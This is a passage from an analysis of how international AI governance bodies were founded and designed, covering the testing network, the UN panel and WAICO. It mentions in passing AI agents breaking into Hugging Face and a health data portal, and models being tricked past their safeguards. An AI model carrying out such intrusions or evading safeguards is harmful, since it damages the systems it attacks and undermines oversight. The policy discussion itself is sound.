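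A neutral AI laboratory would have trouble building expertise, because it would have to hire from the companies and the few national institutes that employ most of the people who can do the work. It would also hold many countries' most dangerous findings in one place. Governments that worry about leaks when ten institutes share findings may be little happier with one laboratory holding them, particularly if they have no say over whom it employs.

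States might accept inspection anyway because of what others would infer from their acceptance. Koremenos and her coauthors observed that a state's willingness to admit IAEA inspectors reveals something about its goals even before an inspection takes place. A government confident in its developers' safety work could gain by admitting inspectors, and other states would also learn something from a refusal.

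### Fitting the design to the problem

*Rational design* is the theory that states choose an institution's features to suit the problem they want to solve. Koremenos and colleagues described institutions by five variables:

| Variable | What it covers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Who may belong | The G7 admits only rich countries; the UN is inclusive by design |
| Scope | Which issues the rules cover | A 1965 US–Canada deal covered trade in cars; the Antarctic Treaty System covers science, economics and politics |
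| Centralisation | Whether one body carries out important tasks | WTO panels judge trade disputes, but the injured member carries out any retaliation |
| Control | How members take decisions | States have equal votes in the UN General Assembly and weighted votes in the IMF |
| Flexibility | How rules adapt to new circumstances | Trade rules allow temporary escape from some duties; commodity agreements typically expire after five to seven years |

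They then linked these variables to the founders' difficulties. Founders may disagree about how to divide the gains, or be tempted to cheat. They may be numerous or very unequal. They may also be uncertain about one another's behaviour, one another's aims, or the facts, which the theory calls the *state of the world*. The result was 16 conjectures, each predicting how one difficulty affects one variable. Several are relevant to AI testing.

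One explanation is that membership becomes more restrictive when states are unsure of one another's aims. An applicant to a testing network may want safer AI, or it may want to examine other countries' models. Demanding entry requirements help tell these applicants apart. The WTO, for example, makes applicants change their domestic trade rules before it admits them. Each member of the Network takes part through a working institute, and a government that has hired and paid staff for one has shown more commitment than a government that has only signed a declaration.

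Another conjecture is that uncertainty about the state of the world leads to more flexible rules. Nobody knows which AI capabilities will prove most dangerous in three years, so founders should avoid rules that are hard to change. The Network's non-binding joint statement fits this conjecture well. Koremenos and colleagues thought soft law could be a sensible adaptation to uncertainty, though lawyers often treat it as a failure to reach a proper agreement. Flexible terms may also ease the problem Fearon described, because governments should fight less over an agreement they will renegotiate in five years than over one they expect to last for fifty.

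But agreements should also become less flexible as the number of members grows, because each renegotiation takes longer and gives more governments a chance to hold out for concessions. The G7 countries revised their monetary agreements far more often than the forty or so parties to commodity agreements revised theirs. A testing body that kept adding members would face pressure to let a committee update its methods instead of renegotiating them.

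The theory also predicts that states that contribute more get more control. The permanent members of the Security Council have vetoes partly because the UN's founders considered their military and financial support essential. In AI testing, access to American models is probably the most valuable contribution, so the theory implies more control for the United States than its $10 million testing centre would suggest.

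With 16 conjectures, a scholar can find one to fit almost any charter after the fact. Some of the conjectures also conflict. A strong temptation to cheat should make membership more restrictive, while a bitter dispute over dividing the gains should make it more inclusive, because more members make more trades possible. Many problems involve both. Koremenos and colleagues acknowledged this conflict and suggested that founders could restrict membership to address cheating and widen the scope to address the division of gains. This suggestion is useful to someone drafting a charter, but it makes the theory harder to refute.

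Charles Roger (2016), in *Preferences Power and the Emergence of Informal Intergovernmental Organizations*, called changing problems a weak and incomplete explanation for why informal bodies have become so common. He pointed instead to officials who prefer informal bodies because these preserve their own autonomy. The Network's joint statement fits Roger's argument as well as it fits the flexibility conjecture, since institutes that cooperate under a joint statement don't need a parliament to ratify anything. If testing methods became stable, rational design implies that members would want firmer rules, whereas Roger's argument implies that officials who valued their autonomy would still resist them.

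### Founding a rival

Some bodies exist because their founders were unhappy with an older one. Morse and Keohane called this *contested multilateralism* and set three conditions for it. An institution must already be established in the field. A dissatisfied coalition must shift its activity to another institution, either existing or new. The second institution's rules or practices must also conflict with the first's or significantly modify them.

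In their account, the coalition first tries to change the older body from within and fails. It then needs an outside option, such as enough money and members to start again elsewhere. If the older body believes the coalition's threat to leave and no powerful member or official blocks reform, it adapts and the coalition has no reason to go. A rival becomes possible when the older body doesn't believe the threat or someone vetoes the change.

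The World Health Organization (WHO) misjudged such a threat in the 1990s. Health advocates thought it was neglecting a programme to develop vaccines for children, and some tried to move the programme to the World Bank. The WHO responded by closing the programme in 1999. A year later the critics founded GAVI, a vaccine alliance, outside the WHO with heavy support from the Gates Foundation.

The International Renewable Energy Agency is a better comparison for AI because governments led its founding. Germany, backed by Denmark and Spain, thought the International Energy Agency (IEA) was too attached to fossil fuels. In January 2009, 75 states signed up to the new agency, despite resistance from the United States and the IEA's secretariat. Four years later it had well over 100 signatories, including the United States and all but two of the IEA's other members. Meanwhile, the IEA seems to have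 become more positive about renewables.

The energy scholar Thijs Van de Graaf, whom Morse and Keohane cite, considers this case evidence against Keohane's earlier theory, which suggests that governments will save on transaction costs by adding tasks to existing bodies. The case does count against the simple version of that theory, but bargaining inside an old body can also be difficult, especially when its staff and leading members oppose the change, and Germany may have found it easier to start a new one. The two theories differ more clearly over what the new body does, because a body founded only to save on bargaining would not need to contradict existing rules.

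### Legitimacy, imitation and the role of officials

Michael Barnett and Martha Finnemore, in *The Politics, Power, and Pathologies of International Organizations* (1999), drew on sociology to argue that states sometimes create organisations more for what they represent than for what they do. A government may join an AI body because responsible governments are expected to belong to one. Its officials may also copy the familiar structure of a council, a secretariat and expert committees because other governments recognise it as that of a proper organisation.

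Copying can be rational when the original works, and Koremenos and colleagues counted it among the ways states deliberately design institutions. Copying looks more like a search for legitimacy when governments adopt a structure before anyone knows whether it works, or use it for a very different problem. One warning sign would be an AI charter that used the language of nuclear inspection without specifying what inspectors would examine, since a copied model file is much easier to hide than a uranium enrichment plant.

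Barnett and Finnemore also stressed that international officials have power of their own, because they classify problems and define terms. For example, an office that decided whether an intrusion without proven damage counted as an "incident" would affect how dangerous that year's AI systems appeared, even if no government had asked it to.

Staff from existing international organisations often help to create new ones. *International Bureaucrats and the Formation of Intergovernmental Organizations* (2012) reports that they took part in designing 65% of a random sample of intergovernmental bodies. The bodies that states created without them tended to be forums for discussion, which need little expertise.

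The paper's main case is UNAIDS, the joint UN programme on HIV/AIDS. By the early 1990s, six international agencies were running separate AIDS programmes and competing for money. In 1993, wealthy donor countries demanded a single new organisation. All six agencies condemned the idea, yet the donors let them design it. The paper explains this with a model in which governments need officials' expertise but can't make them work hard, and officials who dislike a project may put little effort into it. Governments can get more effort from officials by giving them freedom over the design, which also gives them a chance to protect their own influence. The agencies gave themselves permanent seats on the UNAIDS board, alongside five seats for civil society.

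Morse and Keohane describe the same events as a revolt by donors against the WHO's narrowly medical approach, in which donors threatened to spend the money through their own aid programmes instead. The accounts are reasonably compatible, since donors decided that there would be a new body and officials decided much of its design. Tana Johnson, in *Organizational Progeny* (2014), argued that officials use such opportunities to make new bodies harder for governments to control.

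If officials of existing organisations influenced a new body's design, its charter should show signs of it, such as reserved seats or appointment rights for those organisations. When governments created the IEA, for example, OECD staff secured the right for their Secretary-General to nominate the IEA's executive director.

### Founding after a shock

The IEA also shows how a crisis can produce a new body. After the oil shock of 1973, industrialised countries wanted to coordinate their use of oil reserves. The OECD was the natural place to do this, but its decisions required unanimity and some members blocked action. The others, led by the United States, founded the IEA in 1974. After the Chernobyl accident of April 1986, governments moved even faster and adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents that September.

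A shock can persuade governments that a risk they had thought remote is real, and it can make delay embarrassing. Shocks are less useful for explaining the form of the response. The oil shock made governments want to coordinate in 1974, but they needed a new organisation because the OECD was deadlocked. Bodies founded in a hurry may also be too narrow, with rules designed around the most recent accident.

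In AI, the US-China incident channel fits this account best. The two governments agreed on it in the same year that AI agents broke into Hugging Face and an Australian health data portal, although the timing alone doesn't show that these events persuaded either leader. The Network fits less well because it dates from 2024, before those intrusions. If the sudden progress of chatbots in 2022 and 2023 counts as a shock, then so do other successful products, and nearly every body in a fast-moving field will have followed one.

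### What WAICO is for

Observers disagree about why China founded WAICO and why others joined. According to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), President Xi Jinping presented it as an answer to the call of the Global South, the developing countries of Asia, Africa and Latin America. CISS's *From Shanghai to the World* (2026), the notes to a podcast from a centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, also stresses representation and 5,000 training places for those countries. UN Secretary-General Guterres called WAICO a "natural development" of an initiative Xi proposed in 2023, and said that a handful of countries or companies should not govern AI.

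Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, praised China's leadership at the launch and said WAICO could become a leading institution in shaping AI's future. Anna Sytnik notes in *Интеллектуальное большинство* ("The Intellectual Majority") that Kazakhstan had joined Pax Silica, an American-led technology alliance, only a month earlier. This suggests a practical motive as well, since a country without large AI companies has good reason to seek technology from both sides.

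Sytnik, a member of a Russian expert council on the BRICS group of emerging economies, also argues that the UN isn't enough because it can bring 193 states together to discuss principles but doesn't provide chips, cloud computing or rights to use models. WAICO promises training and joint projects, and China has offered 30 countries a weather-warning system. But she asks whether WAICO will give developing countries real technological weight or merely extend Chinese influence, and advises Moscow to keep talking to other AI powers.

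One Western criticism is that WAICO is part of a Chinese strategy of building parallel institutions. Michael Caster of the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 makes this argument in *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a collection of comments published by CEIAS, a think tank in Bratislava. He fears that WAICO will make state control of information seem normal by training officials and setting standards, even if it never replaces an existing forum. He concedes that China's bid for leadership has so far been more aspiration than impact.

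Veronika Blablová, a researcher at the think tank, thinks critics may be wrong to start from rules and norms. To her, WAICO seems mostly to group together AI projects that China was already running with individual countries. It could still bring China more partners, support for its positions at the UN and new users for Chinese models. She also thinks WAICO could improve safety by encouraging more rigorous testing. Studies have found some leading Chinese models easier to trick into ignoring their safeguards than comparable Western ones. In the same collection, the economist Alicia García Herrero describes a wider Chinese effort to make open-weight models the global default, and doubts that companies can earn much from models that anyone can download.

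The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China’s AI club* warns against dismissing WAICO as theatre, since it doesn't need formal authority to affect how countries use AI. That seems right, because a ministry whose staff trained on Chinese models may keep using them whatever WAICO's council decides.

Most of these descriptions are compatible. China can gain customers and diplomatic support while other members gain training, much as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty offered peaceful nuclear technology to states that renounced nuclear weapons. Koremenos and colleagues would expect such exchanges where members' needs differ widely. The descriptions differ mainly on who will control WAICO. If it is mainly a channel for Chinese aid, most of its money will come from China and its projects will resemble China's earlier bilateral ones. If members share control, they should sometimes be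 able to adopt a standard or a budget that Beijing dislikes.

The membership gives the power theories some support. According to Sytnik, China's foreign minister counted 38 founding states by 12 August 2026, none of them from the G7 or the EU. Seven of the eleven BRICS members had signed. Of the other four, the United Arab Emirates belongs to Pax Silica, Saudi Arabia relies on agreements with American companies, Egypt seems to be keeping its options open and India wants to speak for the Global South itself. The US government has drafted a warning that countries joining a competing Chinese system could lose their place in Pax Silica. If it carried out the threat, states would be choosing between blocs partly to avoid exclusion, which would fit Gruber's argument.

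Other features of WAICO fit these explanations less well. China has the most to contribute of any founder, but it has one vote like every other member, contrary to the conjecture that states that contribute more get more control. Hosting the headquarters may compensate China for its equal vote. WAICO also only partly meets Morse and Keohane's conditions for a rival, because it is hard to name an established body whose rules it contradicts. That would change if it adopted testing standards incompatible with the Network's.

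### Telling the explanations apart

A single charter can fit several explanations, so the most useful evidence is what only one of them predicts. For example, rivals agreeing to share an independent laboratory would be strong evidence for the neutral-expert account, while a headquarters in the leading founder's largest city is compatible with nearly all the explanations. The table lists the main predictions, with WAICO in the last row for comparison.

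| Explanation | Who joins | Who hosts or controls the body | Does it duplicate an existing body? | Does founding follow an accident? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bargaining costs | States that expect many deals with one another | Whoever makes dealing easiest | No; members extend an old body if they can | Not necessarily |
| Power and distribution | Partners of a leading state, and states that fear exclusion | The leading state | Yes, if this helps the leading state | No; it follows shifts in power |
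| Neutral expert | Rivals as well as friends | Independent staff, in a country outside the rivalry | No; it supplies missing expertise | Not necessarily |
| Rational design | Few states if aims are doubtful; more if gains are hard to divide | States in proportion to what they contribute | Only if the old body suits the problem badly | Only if the accident changes the problem |
| Rival founding | States unhappy with an older body | The leaders of the unhappy coalition | Yes, with conflicting rules | No; it follows failed reform |
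| Legitimacy and imitation | States that want to look responsible | A prestigious host, with a familiar structure | Often | Sometimes, if the public expects a response |
| Officials' initiative | States that need the officials' expertise | Existing organisations, through seats or appointments | Rarely; officials protect their own tasks | Not necessarily |
| Shock | States that the accident hurt or frightened | Whoever can act fastest | No; it fills a gap that the accident exposed | Yes, usually soon |
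| *WAICO, as observed* | *38 founders by August 2026, none from the G7 or EU* | *Shanghai hosts; members have equal votes* | *Partly, in technical standards and training* | *No; its founders cite development and representation* |

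## Choosing between a joint statement, a UN resolution and a treaty

Governments founding a body have to choose what kind of document will establish it. The Network is based on a joint statement, the UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue on a General Assembly resolution, and WAICO on a treaty. The choice affects who in each country has to approve the body, whether it can hire staff, and how easily its members can later turn it into something else.

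### What each form costs and buys

In outline, the three forms compare as follows.

| | Joint statement | UN General Assembly resolution | Treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval at home | Ministers or officials | The government, through its UN delegation | Usually the government, then parliament |
| Speed in the AI example | Six months from a statement of intent to the Network's launch | Eleven months from a decision in principle to detailed terms | About a year from proposal to signature, then ratification |
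| Legal personality | None | The UN's | Usually its own |
| Privileges for staff | None | Those of UN staff and experts | Its own, as the members and the host country agree |
| Binding force on states | None | Generally none | Binds the states that ratify |
| How members change it | By agreeing on something else | By another resolution | By amendment, often with new ratifications |

The drafting times differ less than the reputation of treaties for slowness suggests. Much of a treaty's delay comes after signing, when each state has to ratify it, which in the United States normally requires the consent of two-thirds of the Senate. A joint statement does not need ratification. According to NIST's *FACT SHEET*, the Network's members finished their first joint test before they formally launched the Network.

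*Legal personality* is the capacity to hold rights and duties in one's own name. An organisation that has it can employ people, own a building, sign contracts and bring claims. After assassins killed the UN's mediator in Palestine, Count Folke Bernadotte, in 1948, the International Court of Justice advised that the UN could itself demand compensation. The Network has no legal personality, so it can't employ staff. If a joint test needs rented computers, a member has to sign the contract under its own country's law and pay from its own budget.

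Privileges and immunities protect an organisation from interference by its host country. Typically, local courts can't try its staff for their official work, and police can't search its offices or seize its files. For a testing body, the protection of files may matter most. A laboratory with that protection could promise a developer that no court would make it hand over a list of a model's weaknesses. The Network's members keep their results in national offices, within reach of national courts and, in many countries, freedom-of-information requests. Immunity also means that a company that loses money through a leak or a botched test may have nobody to sue.

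A body inside the UN shares the UN's legal personality and immunities, so a resolution is an easy way to get both. But the General Assembly can mostly only make recommendations to states. Although it can instruct the Secretary-General to recruit forty experts, it can't require the United States to give them data.

International lawyers call binding agreements *hard law*, in contrast to soft law. Hardness is a matter of degree, commonly measured by *obligation* (whether the text binds), *precision* (how exactly it specifies what members must do) and *delegation* (how much power it gives someone else, such as a court, to interpret and apply it). An agreement can be high on one and low on the others. A treaty that obliges its members to "promote cooperation" is binding but imprecise, so it requires very little of them. The UN resolution on AI is precise about the number of experts and the length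 of meetings but hardly obliges states to do anything.

### When informality is enough

*Informal Intergovernmental Organizations (IIGOs)* (Vabulas and Snidal, 2011) examines groups of states, such as the G20, that meet regularly and share an understanding of their purpose but have no founding treaty or independent secretariat. Governments give up less autonomy in these groups than in formal organisations, need less negotiation, and can adapt the groups more easily. They also keep more control over information. Western intelligence services have reportedly exchanged secrets through the Club de Berne since 1971, and outsiders know almost nothing about its work.

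Manulak and Snidal's *The Supply of Informal International Governance* counts 27 informal bodies in 1990 and more than 140 now, while the number of formal intergovernmental organisations grew only from 320 to 340. The count may slightly exaggerate the growth, since an informal group that stopped meeting decades ago is easy to overlook.

The Network nearly fits this description, but technical offices run it, and Vabulas and Snidal reserve their term for groups in which ministers or heads of government deal with one another. It otherwise has the advantages and weaknesses they describe. Members can leave easily, and because no parliament debated the Network, few politicians have a stake in defending it.

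Vabulas and Snidal expected states to choose an informal body when enforcement isn't central to the job, and a formal one when they need independent monitoring. Enforcement isn't central to comparing test methods, because an institute that quietly uses different settings mostly spoils its own comparison. Monitoring matters more for incident reporting, because a government that keeps quiet about an accident may never be found out. The US-China incident channel is still soft law, probably because the secrecy that makes cheating tempting also makes both governments unwilling to accept binding duties.

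According to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026), about 400 scientists, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called in October 2026 for an international body to set standards for containing AI systems with advanced hacking abilities and to keep a registry of serious incidents. They argued that the industry's voluntary commitments are not enough. Governments could found the registry with a joint statement, but they would need a treaty or matching national laws to make the containment standards binding on developers.

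Governments can later replace the form they first choose. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, a set of negotiated trade rules, operated for 47 years with a borrowed secretariat before the WTO replaced it in 1995. Vabulas and Snidal attribute the change to governments wanting stronger enforcement after they had learned the value of cooperation. But they warn that some states use an informal body to block a formal one.

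### The wording of the Network's founding texts

Leaders of ten countries and the European Union agreed on the Network's first founding text at a summit in South Korea on 21 May 2024. The *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), which the UK government published, expresses a "shared intent to take steps toward fostering common international scientific understanding" of AI safety. Treaties normally use "shall" to impose a duty, whereas this wording records an intention and doesn't commit the signatories to particular steps or to reaching a common understanding.

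They then listed what the steps "may include", such as strengthening one another's research, sharing information about models' capabilities and risks, creating evaluations together, and "the monitoring of AI harms and safety incidents". A government could do none of this without contradicting the text.

Incident monitoring had been dropped by the time the Network began work. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission Statement* (2024), issued in San Francisco on 21 November, lists research, testing, guidance and inclusion as its four priorities and doesn't mention incidents. A treaty organisation that dropped one of its listed functions would at least have had to explain why, but the wording "may include" left the Network's members free to take up testing without incident monitoring. This is partly why no current arrangement covers both.

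The signatories changed too. Germany and Italy had joined the Seoul Statement but are not separate members of the Network, although the European Commission is a member. Kenya had not joined the Seoul Statement but became a founding member of the Network. The signatories were also heads of technical offices instead of national leaders, and such officials can speak for their own programmes but usually not for a foreign or security ministry.

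Each of the four priorities in the Mission Statement begins with "We plan", and each contains either "as appropriate" or "where appropriate". Under testing, for example, the work "may include" joint exercises and sharing results from domestic evaluations, as appropriate. If the British institute found a way to make an American model help with a cyberattack, nothing in the statement would oblige it to tell its Japanese counterpart. The British institute would decide for itself whether sharing was appropriate, since the statement doesn't name anyone to judge that.

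A member can have good reason not to share a finding. It might be classified, covered by a confidentiality agreement with the developer, or more useful to attackers than to the Japanese. A tighter text could have listed these reasons and asked members to say which one they were relying on. "As appropriate" covers all of them, but it also allows a member to withhold a finding to spare a national company bad publicity.

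The Mission Statement also lacks most of what a treaty charter would contain. It has no voting rule, so members have to agree informally, including on whom to admit. *Soft Pooling* (Abbott and Biersteker, 2024) points out that states can make collective decisions this way without accepting legal duties or handing power to an organisation. The Network's testing guidance is a modest example of such a decision. Informal agreement suits technical advice, which an institute can ignore if it is unconvinced, better than it would suit a decision to warn the public about a member's leading company.

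There is no common budget either. At the launch, governments and private donors announced more than $11 million for research on synthetic content, such as faked images and recordings. Over a third of the money came from foundations and a fund that AI developers had helped set up. Each donor controlled its own share. The $3.8 million American share was to come through USAID, the aid agency that the Trump administration closed in 2025, and other members had no right to ask what happened to it.

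The statement creates no duties, so it has no rules for disputes about whether a member has met them. It has no procedure for leaving, or for resolving disagreements when two institutes test the same model and get different results. NIST announced before the launch that the American institute would be the first chair and that members would meet in San Francisco to discuss governance, structure and how often to meet.

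### The change of December 2025

A year later the members replaced "AI Safety Institutes" in the Network's name with "Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science" and shifted its focus to the science of measuring and evaluating AI. The UK government announced the changes on 9 December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Britain became Network Coordinator, with the loosely defined task of helping to shape the members' work.

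The members could do all this at a working meeting because they had no treaty to amend. Changing a treaty organisation can take far longer. In 1999 the IAEA's members approved an amendment to enlarge its board of governors, but 25 years later too few of them had ratified it for it to enter into force.

On the favourable reading, the members used this flexibility well. The old name no longer described them, since Britain had replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its institute's name in February 2025 and the American institute had dropped "Safety" that June. American officials also removed the word from a research consortium's name in May 2026, as FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reported. A treaty that committed its members to "AI safety" might have given the Trump administration a reason to withdraw. Instead, the American centre hosted the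 San Diego meeting, and the Network went on to complete its testing guidance. Rebecca Finlay, who heads the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings companies and civil society together, called the Network one of the most tangible policy innovations to come out of the AI summits in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (2026).

The critical reading of the new name starts from the removal of "safety", which MLex noted in its headline, *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'*. In San Francisco the members had described their institutes' purpose as advancing safety, explaining the risks of advanced AI and suggesting solutions. In the British announcement, "safety" appears only in the old name, and "risk" doesn't appear at all. The announcement stresses public trust, adoption and jobs. It also describes the Network's original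 purpose as measuring and evaluating capabilities, which is narrower than what the founders had stated.

NIST gave a different account again in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), saying that the American centre takes part to "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". Members who disagree about the Network's purpose can't appeal to its charter, the Mission Statement, because it doesn't bind any of them.

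The critics are right that the Network has lost something, because its members' plan to agree on what test results mean has faded. Their work on testing dangerous abilities probably continues. UK AISI reported that after the Seoul meeting in 2026 the members would work on best practices for AI agents, and Canada's institute has written for the Network about which details of chemical, biological and cyber tests evaluators should withhold. At the launch in 2024, the members also issued a joint statement on assessing risks and made a shared approach to interpreting tests one of their four priorities. A test can show that a model completes thirty of fifty hacking tasks, but whether thirty is too many is a judgement about safety, which the members now seem to make separately.

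### What a soft-law network could not prevent

In September 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the British institute until American authorities had reviewed them, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. One member's government had thus obstructed the Network's coordinator without breaking any commitment to it. The administration had reversed the request by 11 October, according to The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. The British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had lobbied for the reversal. When asked whether it would last, he said a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

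A treaty could have required the Americans to consult Britain first, but it probably wouldn't have achieved much more. States that sign treaties on sensitive subjects usually keep an exception for national security, and a government determined to control who sees its companies' models would have insisted on a wide one. A binding duty might also have turned the disagreement, which lasted a few weeks, into a legal dispute that could have taken longer to settle.

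### The scientific panel's terms

Resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), is the founding text of the UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue. It is much more precise than the Network's texts. The Assembly adopted it without a vote on 26 August 2025, after months of talks.

The panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General holds an open call for candidates and recommends a list of 40, whom the Assembly appoints. The list has to balance regions and genders and take account of countries at different levels of technological development. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees can't serve. Candidates and members must disclose financial, professional and personal interests that might affect their impartiality. The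 members elect two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country.

More than 2,600 people applied for the first panel. When the Assembly appointed it on 12 February 2026, the consensus of the previous August no longer held. The United States requested a recorded vote and called the panel a "significant overreach", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The Assembly approved the list of members by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay voting against. Ukraine supported the panel but abstained because it objected to an expert nominated by Russia who, it said, had close links to Russian state institutions.

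The vote shows an advantage of a resolution over an informal network. A large majority could go ahead against the wishes of the United States, which has the most advanced AI industry and could probably have blocked the decision in the Network. However, the panel has no right to anything that American companies or agencies choose to withhold.

The resolution also limits the panel to non-military AI and requires its yearly report to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The panel may therefore report how often a type of safeguard fails, but it shouldn't tell governments to ban models that lack a better one. Its task is to synthesise and analyse existing research, which leaves no obvious room for it to test models itself.

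On 1 July 2026, less than five months after its appointment, the panel released a preliminary report covering seven areas, from the economy to child safety (Xinhua, *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, 2026). *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) objects that the panel warns against safety assessments by the developers themselves but relies heavily on developers' evidence for its own claims about capabilities. The criticism is fair, but because the panel can only review existing research, it will have trouble avoiding this problem while developers produce so much of that research. Finlay's proposal to link the panel with the Network's institutes would help if the institutes are allowed to publish what they find.

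Tucker and colleagues also asked how far governments could influence the panel's conclusions. They compared it with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, where governments approve the summaries for policymakers line by line. Resolution 79/325 contains no such step and only requires the co-chairs to hear the Assembly's views, up to twice a year. But the resolution doesn't settle how members should handle disagreements among themselves, and Britain urged them in February to agree on procedures for this and publish them. The preliminary report presented a broad consensus with the remark that "no member endorses every point", which doesn't identify the disputed points.

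Keeping governments at a distance also has a drawback. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for 134 developing countries, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that scientists need freedom from political influence to be credible, while governments need assessments that take account of political realities. Having governments approve a text line by line is slow and may weaken it, but a government that has approved a finding will struggle to dismiss it later.

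### The yearly dialogue and the money

The Global Dialogue meets once a year for up to two days, alternating between Geneva and New York, alongside another UN meeting. Governments, companies, researchers and civil society discuss subjects that include safe AI systems, human rights, open-source models and help for countries with little computing power. They also hear the panel's report. Two co-chairs then write their own summary, so governments don't have to negotiate its wording and nobody has to act on it. The second Dialogue, due in New York in 2027, should go slightly further, because its co-chairs are to consult governments and seek "common understandings" on priorities for governing AI.

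The resolution gives neither body a budget. It asks the Secretary-General to support them "within existing resources", and encourages states, companies and foundations to make voluntary contributions, which must be public. Three existing UN bodies, including the International Telecommunication Union, supply the panel's secretariat. At a UN press conference in February 2026, a journalist pointed out that the UN expected to run out of money in July, the month of the first Dialogue. Guterres replied that he had no doubt funding would be found.

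By July the panel had named its donors as Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund. According to Tucker and colleagues, it didn't state the amounts or any conditions, and it didn't publish its members' declarations of interests. The resolution's wording helps explain these gaps. It requires contributions to be public without specifying how much detail to give, and it requires candidates to disclose their interests as part of their nomination but doesn't require anyone to publish them.

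The Assembly may decide whether to continue the panel and the Dialogue at a review in its eighty-second session, which opens in September 2027. The first panel members serve until February 2029, so the Assembly could change or end the panel before their terms end.

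## Members, votes, money and exit in a treaty charter

The WAICO agreement contains most of the clauses that the Network's Mission Statement lacks, including rules on votes, money and exit. Russia's foreign ministry has published the text, and Konstantinos Magliveras, a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, examined its main clauses in an August 2026 article.

### What the organisation may do

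Article 2 gives WAICO four purposes: to make human-centred AI available to all, to expand cooperation in an open and non-discriminatory environment, to narrow the gap in access to AI, and to address AI's risks together while promoting safe and trustworthy systems. Article 3 lists several concrete functions for widening access, including a platform that matches members who need AI products with members who supply them. It lists nothing comparable for addressing risk, where the nearest functions are aligning governance rules and technical standards, and sharing best practices.

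These lists matter because an international organisation has only the powers its members gave it, plus any others it needs to do its job. In the Bernadotte case, the International Court of Justice inferred one of these additional powers, a right to claim compensation that the UN Charter doesn't mention. The Court applied the limit on powers in 1996, when it declined to answer the WHO's question about whether using nuclear weapons would be lawful, because the question fell outside the WHO's work on health.

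By the same reasoning, WAICO could probably justify testing a model that a member had volunteered, because Article 2 mentions risks and Article 3 mentions standards. It would be much harder for WAICO to justify ordering a developer to hand over a model.

Article 3 also limits WAICO to civilian AI. This makes the agreement easier for defence ministries to accept, but testers would find it hard to separate civilian from military AI. A model that can find weaknesses in a hospital's network for the hospital can also find them for an army, so a member that disliked a hacking evaluation could object that it was military. Despite this limit, at WAICO's first meeting an Iranian foreign ministry official urged countries to counter the military use of AI, according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*. WAICO could do little about military use without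 amending its agreement.

### Two organs and no technical panel

WAICO has only a Council, in which every member sits, and a secretariat. The Council elects a chairperson at its yearly plenary session "with due regard to equitable geographical distribution". Magliveras points out that the agreement doesn't describe the chairperson's powers, which the Council will presumably define in its rules of procedure.

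The IAEA has a third organ, a board smaller than the full membership that meets several times a year. Without such a board, a council of nearly forty governments will struggle to supervise anything in detail, and much of the work will fall to the staff in Shanghai. Sytnik similarly objects that equal votes in the Council don't give members an equal part in preparing its decisions. The founders asked for regional balance in choosing the chairperson and the secretariat but didn't require regions to take turns.

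She also objects that WAICO has no permanent, independent body of scientific and technical experts, although it intends to help align technical standards for AI. If the secretariat proposed a standard that suited one country's developers, a delegate from Lesotho or Dominica would have no independent experts inside the organisation to ask whether it was technically sound.

The Council could fill this gap without amending the treaty, because it may create subsidiary bodies and working groups. Iran has already proposed a department for AI ethics. But the Council can vote to abolish any body it creates, and experts who know this may avoid embarrassing the members who appointed them. A panel written into the charter, with fixed terms and a right to publish without approval, would be safer but harder to reform if its expertise became dated, which is a real drawback in AI. A sensible compromise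 would put the panel's independence in the treaty and let the Council decide its size and subjects.

### Who may join

Any state can join, and Article 10 sets no criteria. But the Council must approve applications, so the members could in principle reject one.

The most complete public list of signatories is in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, published by SESEC, a European project that follows standardisation in China. It names the first 29 signatories and eight later ones, including Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica. One more signatory brought the total to 38, the figure China's foreign ministry still gave on 9 November. The ministry calls all 38 "founding members", though a signature alone doesn't make a state a member.

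Kenya is the only state on SESEC's list that also belongs to the Network. Singapore, another member of the Network, was still considering an invitation in September, according to Sytnik, and Bangladesh had chosen to be an observer. The Council can grant observer status to states and to intergovernmental organisations. The European Union could probably become only an observer, since full membership is for states.

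In November 2026, shortly before a summit of Pacific economies in Shenzhen, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, also invited the United States to join, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC summit*, which cites the South China Morning Post. Beijing gives up little by making the offer, because under the agreement's terms the United States would get one vote among 39 in an organisation headquartered in China.

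Open membership suits an organisation that mainly offers training and joint projects, because a new member with little to contribute does no harm. It would suit a testing body less well, since some applicants might join mainly to get the other members' testing methods.

### Counting the votes

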